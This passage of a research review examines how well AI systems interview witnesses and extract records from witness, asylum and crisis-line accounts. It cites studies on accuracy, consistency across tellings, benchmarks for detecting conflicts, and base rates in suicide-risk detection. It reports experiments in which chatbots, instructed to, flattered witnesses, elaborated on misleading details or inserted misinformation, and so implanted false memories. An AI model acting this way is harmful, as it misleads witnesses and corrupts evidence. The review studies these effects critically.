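Untrained students asked the questions in 38 of Sun and colleagues' interviews. In the other 40, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions and a researcher read them aloud. The chatbot obtained a similar number of different correct details to the students, but needed about 11 questions per interview where they needed 23. Sun and colleagues conclude that the chatbot followed good practice competently. That seems generous, because its instructions asked for open questions throughout, yet 63% of its questions were closed and only one was open.

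Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, tested models that were newer but still well behind those of late 2026. They asked GPT-4 to write the next question for 100 excerpts based on real investigative interviews. Invitations made up 67.8% of its questions, compared with 5.4% for people with a background in psychology. But when GPT-4 Turbo had to interview simulated children, each with nine true details to disclose, it elicited an average of 1.6 of these, while professionals who had received feedback on earlier practice interviews elicited 5.4.

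Järvilehto and colleagues' transcripts suggest why. The simulated children often changed the subject, and the model followed them. One child mentioned liking the film *Madagascar*, and the interview moved on to its penguins. When a child answered "I don't know", the model sometimes changed the topic or ended the interview. It might do the same when a frightened person avoids a subject, leaving a gap in the account that no extraction system can fill. However, the model elicited very few wrong details.

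In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers instructed a voice version of GPT-4o from June 2025 to ask one question at a time, but it asked a multi-part question in 28.7% of its turns that contained a question. Multi-part questions make extraction harder because "yes" could answer either part. The researchers deliberately used a simple prompt, so a more careful design might do better.

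Chatbots can also implant false memories. Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One group filled in a survey, another answered a chatbot that only read out its script, and a third used a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If a witness wrongly confirmed the camera, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and elaborated on the footage of the robbers' vehicle. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test.

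| Group | False memories at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details that each person could have accepted. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference at first between the scripted chatbot and the survey, so the chat format alone probably did little harm. The agreeing chatbot led people to accept more false details, as the researchers had designed it to do. Its results show how flattery can mislead a witness, but an interviewer with different instructions might have a much smaller effect. The gap between the agreeing chatbot's group and the control group shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points in a week because the control group's errors increased.

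*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) followed this with a 180-participant experiment in which chatbots inserted subtle misinformation into a conversation, which also increased false memories. In both experiments, the chatbots had bad instructions.

Dando and Adam tested a more careful chatbot, ChatCharlie, which took a first account ten minutes after the event by asking simple questions based on British police guidance. A week later, witnesses who had used it gave an interviewer an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had given their first account to a person and 38 for those who had given none. Accuracy was 89%, 90% and 85% respectively. The effect on invented details is unclear, because the paper's text says that both groups with a first account invented fewer than the third group, while its figures show that they invented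 more. Even so, a chatbot that collects answers without commenting on them seems to help witnesses more than it harms them.

### Why the questions belong in the test material

Suppose a witness in Chan and colleagues' experiment answers "yes" to the question about the camera. An extraction system that receives only the witness's words has nothing to extract. One that receives the whole exchange might record that the robbers came by car, but the interviewer supplied that detail, and the witness was only answering about the camera. If the record lists the car as "stated", it attributes the interviewer's mistake to the witness.

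Test material for extraction should therefore include the interviewer's turns, and the reference record should note whether the narrator volunteered each value or agreed to it. In the woman's call, she brought up the knife herself, early on, but denied seeing a weapon when the call-taker asked about one. This difference doesn't settle which answer is right, but an investigator would want to know about it. For the same reason, when researchers remove the interviewer's words from narrative datasets, as Giuliani and colleagues did, the datasets have limited value for testing extraction.

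Software can label question types reliably. In *Automated Question Type Coding Of Forensic Interviews And Trial Testimony*, Szojka and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa on 351,920 questions put to alleged victims of child sexual abuse aged 3 to 17. The model classified questions as invitations, wh- questions, option-posing questions or non-questions, and its labels matched those of human coders 95% of the time (kappa = 0.93). Because the questions came from real interviews and court testimony, the result is more relevant to difficult accounts than most in this field.

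### Software that scores recall

Coding by hand is slow, and several teams have asked language models to do it. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, had volunteers read a story and retell it. They gave GPT-4 a list of the story's clauses and asked which appeared in each of 30 retellings. Three of the researchers did the same by hand. GPT-4's estimates of the share of people who recalled each clause correlated at 0.94 with the average of the researchers' estimates.

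This impressive correlation is between averages, so a scorer that gave slightly too much credit to every clause could still achieve it. Georgiou and colleagues found a problem of this kind with their longest story, where people condensed several clauses into one and GPT-4 often counted all of them as recalled. In a record of an assault, the same error could turn "he attacked me" into a list of separate acts that the woman never described.

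Other results vary widely. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score story recall by 28 older adults, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.65, even though people had corrected the transcripts. According to *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, some other methods have reached about 0.99, but mainly on passages of around 60 words.

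Checking a retelling against a list is also easier than extraction, because the list specifies what to look for and the model doesn't have to leave fields blank or notice contradictions. These studies support using models to help score recall, with human checks, but they don't show that a model can produce the record itself.

Georgiou and colleagues also gave some readers stories with the clauses shuffled. Those readers tended to recall the clauses in an order closer to the original, sensible one than the order they had read. An orderly account therefore doesn't prove that a narrator remembers the order of events, because people can reconstruct a sequence that makes sense.

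### Calm volunteers and short delays

Most of these witnesses were calm volunteers who had watched a film lasting a minute or two. They knew that nothing depended on their answers, and they spoke within hours or days to a polite interviewer who wanted a full account. The children in Sun and colleagues' study were witnesses rather than victims, and their transcripts were tidier than real ones because the researchers removed filler words before coding.

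Few of the experiments involve much stress. Only one of the 17 comparisons that Horry and colleagues used to measure the number of correct details in first accounts came from a high-stress condition. Witnesses in that condition were 98% accurate, the same as those under low stress. This is weak evidence that fear does no harm, because the soldiers who failed to recognize their interrogators had been through something much worse than a laboratory can impose.

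Distraction may be easier to study, and it matters because a person under attack may be looking for a way out or watching a child. In a study by Krix and colleagues, one of those that Horry and colleagues pooled, some witnesses had to divide their attention during the event. Those who then completed the self-administered interview reported an average of 50 correct details, while witnesses who had given the event their full attention reported 113. Both groups averaged about 14 errors, so accuracy was 78% for the distracted witnesses and 89% for the others.

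## Repeated and conflicting accounts

Most witnesses tell their story more than once. Someone who calls the police will probably repeat it to the officers who come to the door, to a detective and perhaps to a court. Asylum applicants in Britain have a screening interview and then at least one main interview. Anyone who has two accounts can compare them, even when nobody knows what happened, and many officials treat a difference as a sign of lying. According to *Untested assumptions*, looking for contradictions between tellings was the most common rule of thumb in a study of members of the Swedish Migration Board, which decides asylum claims.

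A system that merges two accounts into one record can wrongly present any of these differences as resolved, and a caseworker who reads the record won't know the accounts differed.

### Refugees interviewed twice

*Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) tested the assumption that people whose stories change are making them up. The participants were 27 Kosovan Albanians and 16 Bosnians whom Britain had admitted under United Nations group programmes. None had needed to tell their story to gain asylum, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. Herlihy interviewed each person through an interpreter, and 39 of them completed a second interview 3 to 32 weeks later. Each time she asked the same 15 questions about one traumatic event, such as when it happened, and similar questions about a non-traumatic event. The participants said whether each detail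 was central or peripheral to the experience.

The researchers then worked out a rate for each person:

discrepancy rate = details that differed at the second interview, including new ones / details given at the first

Every participant's accounts differed between tellings. The average rate of difference was 0.32, and individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. The rate counts added details as differences, so it isn't an error rate. Somebody who repeated 30 details perfectly and added ten more would score 0.33 without contradicting herself.

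Details that participants called peripheral changed more often than central ones. This fits the usual view of emotional memory, but among the Kosovans alone, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a test that makes fewer assumptions about the data.

The most important finding for asylum policy is that discrepancies increased with the time between interviews among people with many symptoms of post-traumatic stress (r = 0.70), but not among people with few (r = −0.12). If officials treat discrepancies as lies, the most traumatized applicants will look less truthful the longer they wait between interviews. Herlihy and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern in the discrepancies and warn that it could be a chance result. The Bosnians waited an average of 159 days between interviews and the Kosovans 29, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from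 differences between the two groups.

One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group, and later that they had "badly beaten" them. The researchers suggest that his mood may have changed between the interviews. An interpreter had translated both statements, so the difference may also have come from the translation. Other participants had lived through many similar events and may have described a different one the second time, or mixed several together. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* quotes a clinician's report on a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo, who recounted her traumas almost as one continuous event lasting a few months. Her affidavit described separate episodes over several years. A system that merged those two accounts could easily list the same assault twice or combine several assaults into one.

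People also change their answers when no interpreter or asylum office is involved. An article from ISTSS, the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, describes a study by Southwick and colleagues, who gave 59 Gulf War veterans a checklist of 19 experiences one month after their return and again at two years. Fifty-two changed at least one answer. The most frequently changed item was "extreme threat to your personal safety", on which 36% switched, as many from yes to no as from no to yes. That item asks for a judgement, which can change while the memory behind it stays the same. An extracted field recording what the attacker did is therefore likely to be more stable than one recording how much danger the narrator was in.

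### Two interviews about the same film

Herlihy and colleagues couldn't tell which version of a story was right. For *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* (2013), Odinot, Memon and colleagues showed 80 students and university employees a two-minute film of a man stalking a woman as she walked home, so they could check each account against the film. Trained interviewers gave each witness two cognitive interviews. Some witnesses were interviewed straight after the film and again two or seven days later, and others were interviewed seven and nine days after the film.

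Accuracy barely changed, at 84% in the first interview and 83% in the second. But about 21% of what witnesses said the second time was new, even though they had already been asked in the first interview to report everything they could remember. Together, the two interviews gave an average of 78 correct details and 18 errors, compared with 63 and 12 for the first alone. The combined account was more complete but slightly less accurate (81%), so a tester who measured only accuracy would favor using the first interview alone.

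Before scoring, the researchers deleted phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", which a test of extraction would have to keep.

In *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009) use an invented bank robbery to illustrate the kinds of change that can occur between a witness's accounts. The witness, Ms Barnes, describes the robber ten minutes after the robbery and again three months later. The paper then reports how accurate each kind of statement was in experiments, including one by Gilbert and Fisher in 2006. The table shows those figures alongside the ones from Odinot and colleagues.

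| Kind of statement | Ms Barnes's example | Accuracy in Gilbert and Fisher | Accuracy in Odinot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | White man, both times | 95% | 88% |
| Dropped later | Baseball hat, first time only | 93% | 71% |
| Added later | Red shirt, second time only | 87% | About 70% |
| Contradictory | Clean-shaven, then bearded | 49% | Too rare to score |

Contradictory statements were 49% accurate across the two interviews, but the most they could have scored is 50%, because two incompatible answers can't both be right. In nearly every contradiction, then, one of the two answers was true. A record that keeps both will almost always contain the truth, which would be lost if both were discarded as unreliable. The 49% figure rests on few cases, because fewer than 1% of the answers were contradictory.

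Added details were far more common, making up about 22% of answers, and 189 of 192 witnesses gave at least two. Changing the questions between interviews led witnesses to add about ten new details, compared with about six when the questions stayed the same. Ms Barnes may have mentioned the red shirt because somebody finally asked her about his clothes. That is at least as likely as the explanation a lawyer might suggest, that she learned about it from the police.

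### Inconsistent witnesses

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong. Fisher and colleagues reviewed 19 experiments and concluded that courts are mistaken when they also doubt everything else the witness said, as they often do. The correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how accurate they were overall was generally between 0 and 0.35 in size. In Gilbert and Fisher's data, the consistent statements of witnesses with the most contradictions and additions were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for witnesses with the fewest.

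Their explanation is that people process the parts of an event largely separately, so a mistake about a beard is little evidence of a mistake about the getaway. *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) supports this. It sorted testimony about a bank robbery into descriptions and actions of the offender, descriptions and actions of bystanders, and objects, and found that accuracy on one didn't predict accuracy on another. It also found that the number of contradictions did help predict overall accuracy, so inconsistency is still weak evidence of inaccuracy.

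Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, think the correlation between a witness's consistency and accuracy may be more than weak. They argue that details in a witness's story are too hard to count to detect a modest correlation. If a witness says the robber wore pants and later says he wore jeans, a coder could call that consistent or call it a new detail. So they had students memorize 60 simple drawings and list them several times, which removes nearly all doubt about scoring. The students whose lists varied more were less accurate, even on the items they listed every time. Stanley and Benjamin propose that some people report memories they aren't sure of, so they make more mistakes and also change their answers more.

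That is plausible, but remembering a list of drawings is very different from remembering an assault, and Stanley and Benjamin say more realistic studies need to confirm the result. Odinot and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between consistency and overall accuracy. This is in the direction Stanley and Benjamin expect, but it is small enough to be chance. The two sides may disagree mostly about the size of the effect.

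The type of question a witness was asked is a better clue to accuracy than consistency is. Fisher and colleagues report that answers to open requests, such as "Describe the robber", were 97% accurate after a few minutes and 94% accurate after two weeks. Answers to specific questions, such as the colour of his jacket, were 70% and 54% accurate. In another of their experiments, witnesses first tested after two weeks were more consistent but less accurate than those first tested within half an hour, so a stable account can still be partly wrong.

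An extraction system should therefore mark inconsistency on the field where it occurs rather than give the narrator an overall consistency score, which readers would probably take as a measure of honesty. Fisher and colleagues call their conclusions "tentative at best" because most of the work came from two laboratories and used college students who had seen nothing very frightening and were trying to tell the truth. These studies don't show how consistent liars are.

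### What people leave out of the first account

Accounts can differ because narrators find some things hard to disclose, even when they remember them. Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin (2007), in *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews*, spoke to 27 refugees and asylum seekers about their interviews with the Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain. Fifteen had survived rape or sexual torture, and the other 12 had suffered or witnessed other violence. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), the survivors of sexual violence rated the difficulty of disclosing personal information at 3.5 on average, and the others at 1.7. For 13 of the 27, the Home Office interview was the first time they had told anyone what had happened.

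Shame was a common reason for withholding information. One person said, "I only told the interviewer about 10%". People also described flashbacks during the interview, or a feeling that everything around them was unreal, which psychologists call dissociation. People with higher dissociation scores tended to have more difficulty disclosing (a correlation of 0.79).

Interviewers also contributed to the gaps in these accounts. Ten participants said they had wanted to explain but didn't get the chance, because the official seemed more interested in facts about their country and their journey. One of them gave short answers as instructed, and a court later asked why the details were missing. Five survivors had told the Home Office about the sexual violence, and all five said the official had stopped them from saying more. Six had not told the Home Office, and the transcripts didn't make clear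 whether the other four had.

Two people initially forgot details and then withheld them from later interviews because they feared that adding them would make them look dishonest. Suspicion of new details can therefore keep true facts out of the record, and an account can be consistent because its narrator is afraid to add to it.

The study is small, and most participants came from a trauma clinic. On average, they were recalling interviews from more than three years earlier, and the researchers had no transcripts to check against. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2023), a British charity that supports survivors of trafficking and torture, heard about similar problems from professionals it consulted for a briefing. Applicants sometimes didn't know that a fact mattered, or were asked about it directly in only one of their interviews. Some feared traffickers, or suspected that British officials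 were working with the government they had fled. People who had committed violence or betrayed others often left that out, from guilt and mistrust.

In a record, "never mentioned" means that a detail did not come up in the interview. It does not show whether the detail was part of the event. It would help to add whether anybody asked about it and whether the interviewer changed the subject while the narrator was answering, because a blank field leaves out this information even when the full transcript has it.

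### Five kinds of difference

*When does inconsistency matter?*, advice for interviewers from the British security research centre CREST, distinguishes omitted, additional and contradictory information. Extraction also needs categories for corrections and interpreters' errors. In the examples below, the woman from the emergency call gives a full statement on Friday. The last example concerns a neighbour who saw the attack and speaks Bosnian, in which *ruka* can mean "hand" or "arm".

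| Difference | Wednesday | Friday | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "He was here an hour" | "I said an hour, but it was more like ten minutes" | Ten minutes as the current value, an hour as the old one, marked corrected |
| Added detail | Nothing about her phone | "He took my phone" | The new fact, its date and the question that led to it |
| Omission | The argument about keys | Nothing about keys | The argument, stated on Wednesday and not mentioned on Friday |
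| Direct contradiction | "I was on my own" | "My sister was there" | Both statements, marked contradicted, with neither preferred |
| Interpreter error | "He grabbed her hand" | "He grabbed her arm" | The Bosnian word, both translations and a request for a second interpreter |

When a narrator gives two different values, the second is a correction if she says she is changing her answer, and otherwise a contradiction. A system shouldn't treat the latest value as a correction merely because it is the latest. By the time of a later account, her memory has had longer to fade, although she may also be calmer and able to remember more. CREST recommends raising a contradiction with the interviewee, who may have a good explanation. Someone can do that if the record shows both values.

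Software that writes a new summary after each interview can easily mishandle omissions, which is a risk for any tool that condenses asylum interviews for caseworkers. If the newest summary replaces the old one, the argument about keys disappears, although the woman never withdrew it. In Gilbert and Fisher's experiment, details that people mentioned earlier but later left out were 93% accurate.

A system that receives only the English transcript can't tell an interpreter's error from a contradiction. The change from "slapped around" to "badly beaten" in Herlihy and colleagues' study could be either, and only the original recording could show which. Annotators also need a rule for cases like the pants and the jeans. If the second value is a more exact version of the first, the record can keep both wordings but should not mark a conflict.

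### How models handle conflict

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can compare two texts about the same event or topic. The model has to copy out the pairs of clauses that agree, the pairs that conflict, and the clauses whose information appears in only one text. The benchmark has about 22,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers ran 14 open models of up to 35 billion parameters on it.

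Gemma-4-31B did best overall, with an F1 of 61.1% on shared content, 48.6% on conflicts and over 75% on unique content. To find out why conflicts were hard, the researchers split the task into stages. In one test, they gave the model a pair of clauses and asked whether the two conflicted. In another, they gave it all the relevant clauses, unpaired, and asked it to match them up.

| Task for Gemma-4-31B | F1 on shared content | F1 on conflicts |
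|---|---|---|
| Judge a supplied pair | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| Match up supplied clauses | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| Find the pairs in the full texts | 61.1% | 48.6% |

Gemma usually recognized a conflict when shown one, but often failed to find one on its own. The gap is a little exaggerated because judging a pair is a yes-or-no question, so a model can get some right by guessing. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 1.2% at finding conflicts and 58.9% at judging them, though the latter score may reflect little understanding. Guessing is less likely to explain Gemma's 87.3% at judging conflicts.

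Conflicting statements are hard to find partly because they don't resemble each other. When a search tool matched each sentence to the most similar one in the other text, it found the right partner 63% of the time for shared content and 37% of the time for conflicts. Of 300 Gemma errors examined across all the tasks, about 23% were cases where the model found relevant content but copied too much or too little of it, or reworded it. In 6%, it found the right pair but gave it the wrong label.

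Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 22.7% to 50.8% on conflicts after training on about 17,000 labelled pairs of texts, and a quarter of that data produced most of the gain. Achieving the same gain on asylum interviews would probably require labelled interviews to train on.

These scores are weaker evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, because Hossain and Karmaker tested no leading closed model and switched off the built-in reasoning modes of the models that had them. They switched off reasoning after a pilot in which long reasoning didn't improve results. Asking the models to work step by step raised Qwen-3-32B's score on conflicts from 31.6% to 44.1% but slightly lowered Gemma's. Reasoning may well matter more for stronger models.

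The reference answers also came from models. Two models proposed the pairs and three voted on them. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 83% of the conflicts, the lowest figure for any category, so even a perfect system would lose marks. The texts were news articles and peer reviews. Disagreement between two reviewers with different opinions is a different problem from a frightened person whose second account differs from her first.

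The benchmark's most serious limit for this use is that it can't show how often a model invents conflicts, because the researchers left out every pair of texts in which their method found none. This matters because contradictions between two accounts from the same cooperative witness are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 details are contradictory, and that a system catches nine of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would raise about 30 false alarms, and more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Each false alarm could reach an official who takes contradictions as evidence of lying, which is a reason to score conflict detection separately and include false alarms in that score.

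The woman contradicted herself about the weapon within a single call. The multilingual test described earlier is closer to her case because it planted conflicting answers in a single text, but the models only had to answer a question, not fill in a record. A tester could adapt the paired design by splitting her call at the call-taker's question about weapons and treating the two parts as separate texts. The model would have to connect "he had a knife" with "I didn't see one", which doesn't contain the word "knife".

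## Recorded calls to crisis lines and emergency services

Calls to helplines and emergency numbers resemble the accounts that extraction systems will handle more closely than staged events do, because the callers' distress is real. There is no film of the event to check them against, so the calls can only test faithfulness to what the caller said. But on each call a trained call-taker asks set questions and fills in a form, and several teams have scored language models against those forms.

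### What call-takers have to find out

On a crisis line, the call-taker has to find out whether the caller is thinking of suicide, whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, when they intend to act, and whether they are safe now. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024) requires counselors on the US national crisis line to ask about suicide in every conversation. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* puts two opening questions on the counselor's data form, one about thoughts of suicide in the last few days and one about any attempt at self-harm today. A yes to either leads to questions about desire, such as hopelessness or feeling trapped, and about capability, such as earlier attempts, intoxication and available means. According to 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation*, counselors assess immediate safety, listen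 to the caller's story and clarify it, then work out a safety plan with the caller. The caller's account of what happened may therefore come only after the questions about danger.

Other lines ask their questions in a different order. The questionnaire at a hotline in Hangzhou, China, starts with low mood, loss of interest, sleep and appetite, and reaches thoughts of self-harm at item 12 of 20. It then covers the plan, its timing, whether the caller really wants to die, and the number and date of any earlier attempts. Lebanon's national helpline uses five items from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, in order of increasing severity: a wish to be dead, unspecific thoughts of suicide, a method, some intent, and a specific plan with intent.

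Emergency call-takers ask for the location first so that they can send help even if the line goes dead. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reviews how 911 call-takers in Nashville handle calls. To pass its address check, a call-taker must ask for the address in the opening turns, check it against nearby places, and confirm it again before the call ends. A name and phone number are also required. The remaining questions depend on the danger, such as whether a patient is breathing normally or whether the scene is safe for police. The researchers and local experts turned the city's manuals into 2,215 requirements for 57 kinds of call.

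Callers don't keep to this order. *Auto311* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied 11,796 calls to Nashville's non-emergency line and found that 72% of callers gave details the dispatcher hadn't asked for, and 38% of calls involved more than one type of incident. One caller reported an illegally parked car, then noticed its rust and missing bumper and decided it was abandoned. People calling about parked cars are calmer than the woman with Daniel outside, so she would probably stray further from the order.

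Repetition helps extraction. When a call-taker reads an address back, the speech recognition software has another chance to transcribe it correctly. Testers can also compare the system's address with the one the caller confirmed. If the two differ, the system's is probably wrong.

### The completed form as a reference record

Operators in Hangzhou complete their questionnaire straight after each call, and operators in Lebanon fill in theirs during it. They hear the caller's voice, can ask again when an answer is unclear, and apply the same definitions to every call. The forms already exist in large numbers, so using them is much cheaper than annotating transcripts from scratch. Emergency centers could use their own forms to test software before relying on it. *LLMs in the Real World* describes the need for such tests at a 911 center serving 900,000 people, where the supplier of a tool for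 translating text messages had given staff no evaluation data.

Operators make mistakes too, as the police officers in Milne and colleagues' study did. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) matched 545 transcripts from the Lebanese helpline to its database. Of these calls, 171 had more than one record, and in 17 of those (10%) the records disagreed about the caller's suicidal thoughts. This figure leaves out any mistakes that didn't lead to a disagreement.

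Blank answers are another difficulty. The Lebanese operators have separate codes for a question they didn't ask, one that an earlier answer made unnecessary, and one that the caller didn't answer. These codes work much like the status label "never mentioned" but also give the reason. Rather than treat blanks as "no", Ma and colleagues dropped a call if every recorded answer was "absent" but a missing one could have changed the result. This removed 32 calls from one analysis and 16 from another. The Hangzhou data count a caller as having a suicide plan only if they answered yes to that question, so a caller whom nobody asked would count as having no plan.

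Researchers also have to remove identifying details before they can use such calls. The Hangzhou team deleted names, addresses and phone numbers by hand, and the Lebanese helpline used software to remove the names of people, places and organizations. The helpline kept its recordings on site because a voice identifies the speaker and can't be edited out. These precautions are right, but they mean that researchers can't use either dataset to test whether a system records an address correctly.

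### PsyCrisisBench

Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, built the PsyCrisisBench test from calls to the Hangzhou hotline, which received 21,527 calls in 2023. The researchers excluded silent calls, harassment, calls under a minute, requests for information, and repeat calls from the same person. They then took 270 calls that operators had classed as high-risk and 270 others matched on factors including the caller's gender and the time of the call. The calls lasted 33 minutes on average. Whisper transcribed them, which introduced errors.

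Each model read a transcript and answered yes or no on whether the caller was depressed, had thoughts of suicide, had a plan, and was at high risk. The team tested 64 models and retested 38 of them with four worked examples. An answer in the wrong format counted as wrong even if its content was right. For comparison, two trained operators read 270 transcripts each, without access to the recordings or the original forms.

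The last column of the table gives the F1 score software would get by answering "yes" for every call, assuming F1 was calculated for the "yes" answers, as is usual.

| Label | Calls marked yes | Best model | Operators | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 233 of 540 | 0.709 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.729 | 0.60 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 305 | 0.880 (Doubao 1.5) | 0.910 | 0.72 |
| Suicide plan | 196 | 0.779 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.772 | 0.53 |
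| High risk | 270 | 0.907 (QwQ-32B) | 0.897 | 0.67 |

The best models and the operators scored about the same, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals on every label. The comparison slightly favours the models, because a different model scored best in each row and the researchers chose those models using the test calls. It also disadvantages the operators, whose job is to listen and ask questions, not to read thousands of words of faulty transcript. The models matched trained people at reading transcripts, which is a narrower skill than assessing callers. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026.

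The mood scores are poor for everyone. Most models scored between 0.6 and 0.7, hardly better than software that called everybody depressed.

A model can score well on the high-risk label just by detecting that a caller is suicidal. Under the hotline's rule, nobody is high-risk without suicidal thoughts, and 270 of the 305 callers who reported such thoughts were high-risk. Labeling all 305 high-risk would therefore give an F1 of 0.94, higher than any model or operator achieved. Only the other 35 calls test whether a model can tell which suicidal callers are in less danger, which a busy hotline needs to know.

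The models' instructions also defined a high-risk call differently from the hotline, as an immediate crisis that needs urgent intervention. The hotline counts any caller with both suicidal thoughts and a plan as high-risk, and adds up points for other callers based on factors such as earlier attempts and hopelessness. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable answers to the instructions they received.

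### A balanced test and a year of calls

Half of the calls in PsyCrisisBench are high-risk, but in 2023 the 270 high-risk calls came from 21,527 calls, or about 1.3%. This base rate has a large effect on precision. Suppose a system flags 90% of high-risk calls (a sensitivity of 0.9) and leaves 90% of the others alone (a specificity of 0.9). An F1 of about 0.9 on a balanced set implies figures close to these if the errors fall evenly.

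precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

| | Balanced test | All calls in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk calls | 270 | 270 |
| Other calls | 270 | 21,257 |
| High-risk calls flagged | 243 | 243 |
| Other calls flagged | 27 | 2,126 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The system hasn't changed, but nine in ten of its warnings are now false. Its specificity would have to rise to about 98.9% for half of them to be correct.

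True precision would probably be higher than 0.10, because the 21,527 calls include silent and very short ones that any system could dismiss. If those and the other excluded calls made up half of the total, precision would be about 0.19. The real number of high-risk calls may also be higher, since the researchers dropped repeat calls. Neither adjustment brings precision close to 0.90.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after a warning. A supervisor in Hangzhou would have six or seven flagged calls to review each day, and Ma and colleagues argue that it is worth wasting a few minutes to avoid missing someone in danger. But 988 Lifeline (2024) expects counselors to contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and they can't agree on a less invasive plan with the caller. A system that alerted the police automatically at a precision of 0.10 would break that rule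 almost every time.

The same arithmetic applies to any field that is usually empty. Suppose one call in 100 mentions a weapon, and a system detects every mention but also records a weapon in 2% of the other calls. About two-thirds of its weapon entries would be false, even though it filled in the field correctly in 98% of calls.

### What the transcript loses

A transcript leaves out tone, pace and hesitation. Deng and colleagues suggest this is one reason the models did badly on mood. Another is that the hotline uses a clinical definition of depression, while a general-purpose model may treat ordinary sadness as depression.

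One of their experiments supports the second explanation. They fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 520 calls from 2022, and its F1 for mood rose from 0.607 to 0.805. This exceeded the operators' 0.729, even though the model had no access to the audio. The model had learned how this hotline's operators fill in their forms, perhaps including their habits. The words of the call must contain much more information about the mood label than the models without fine-tuning were using.

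Callers' voices still seem to add information beyond their words. Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, which two experts had sorted into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. One model listened to each recording and added notes such as "trembling voice, obvious sobbing" to the transcript. Another model then chose the crisis level from the annotated transcript. The researchers scored these classifications with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three levels.

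| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Measurements of the caller's voice alone | 0.471 |
| A model trained directly on the audio | 0.551 |
| Trained text model, plain transcript | 0.761 |
| Trained text model, transcript with notes on the voice | 0.802 |

The notes improved the score by 0.041, but scores varied by more than that across the five parts of the data used to test each version (a standard deviation of 0.062 with the notes and 0.088 without), so the gain is plausible but not certain. Voice measurements alone did much worse than words alone, at least with so few calls.

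Notes like these need their own field in the extracted record. "Sobbing" describes a sound that someone else could check. In the study's example, the software also wrote that the caller was expressing extreme sadness and helplessness, which is an interpretation. If the record marked such a phrase as "stated", a reader might think the caller had said it. The study scored only the final crisis level, not the notes.

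### Arabic helpline calls

Ma and colleagues' study is smaller than PsyCrisisBench but reports its errors more fully. The calls were in Levantine Arabic and lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers grouped the operators' five answers into two yes/no labels. Callers were "at-risk" if they had a wish to be dead or unspecific suicidal thoughts, and "high-risk" if they had a method, some intent or a plan. The researchers trained models on the Arabic transcripts and on machine translations into English, then tested them on calls not used in training.

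Llama 3.3 70B, working from English translations, was the best model at identifying high-risk calls. It found 16 of 18 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 42. An Arabic-focused model working from the original language found 12 and wrongly flagged 3. The test included only 18 high-risk calls, so this difference doesn't show that translation helps. The 95% interval for Llama's sensitivity is 67% to 97%.

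About 30% of these calls were high-risk. In a service where only 1.3% of calls were high-risk, as in Hangzhou, the English model's measured error rates would give a precision of about 0.07. Ma and colleagues recommend testing on consecutive calls as they arrive and telling staff beforehand how many extra reviews to expect each week.

Their results also show that a single score can hide a useless system. Before training, the Arabic-focused model flagged nobody as high-risk and was still right about 70% of the calls. Other models flagged every or nearly every caller as at-risk. Both kinds of failure produced a macro F1 between 33 and 41 out of 100, so that score alone couldn't distinguish a system that flagged nobody from one that flagged everyone.

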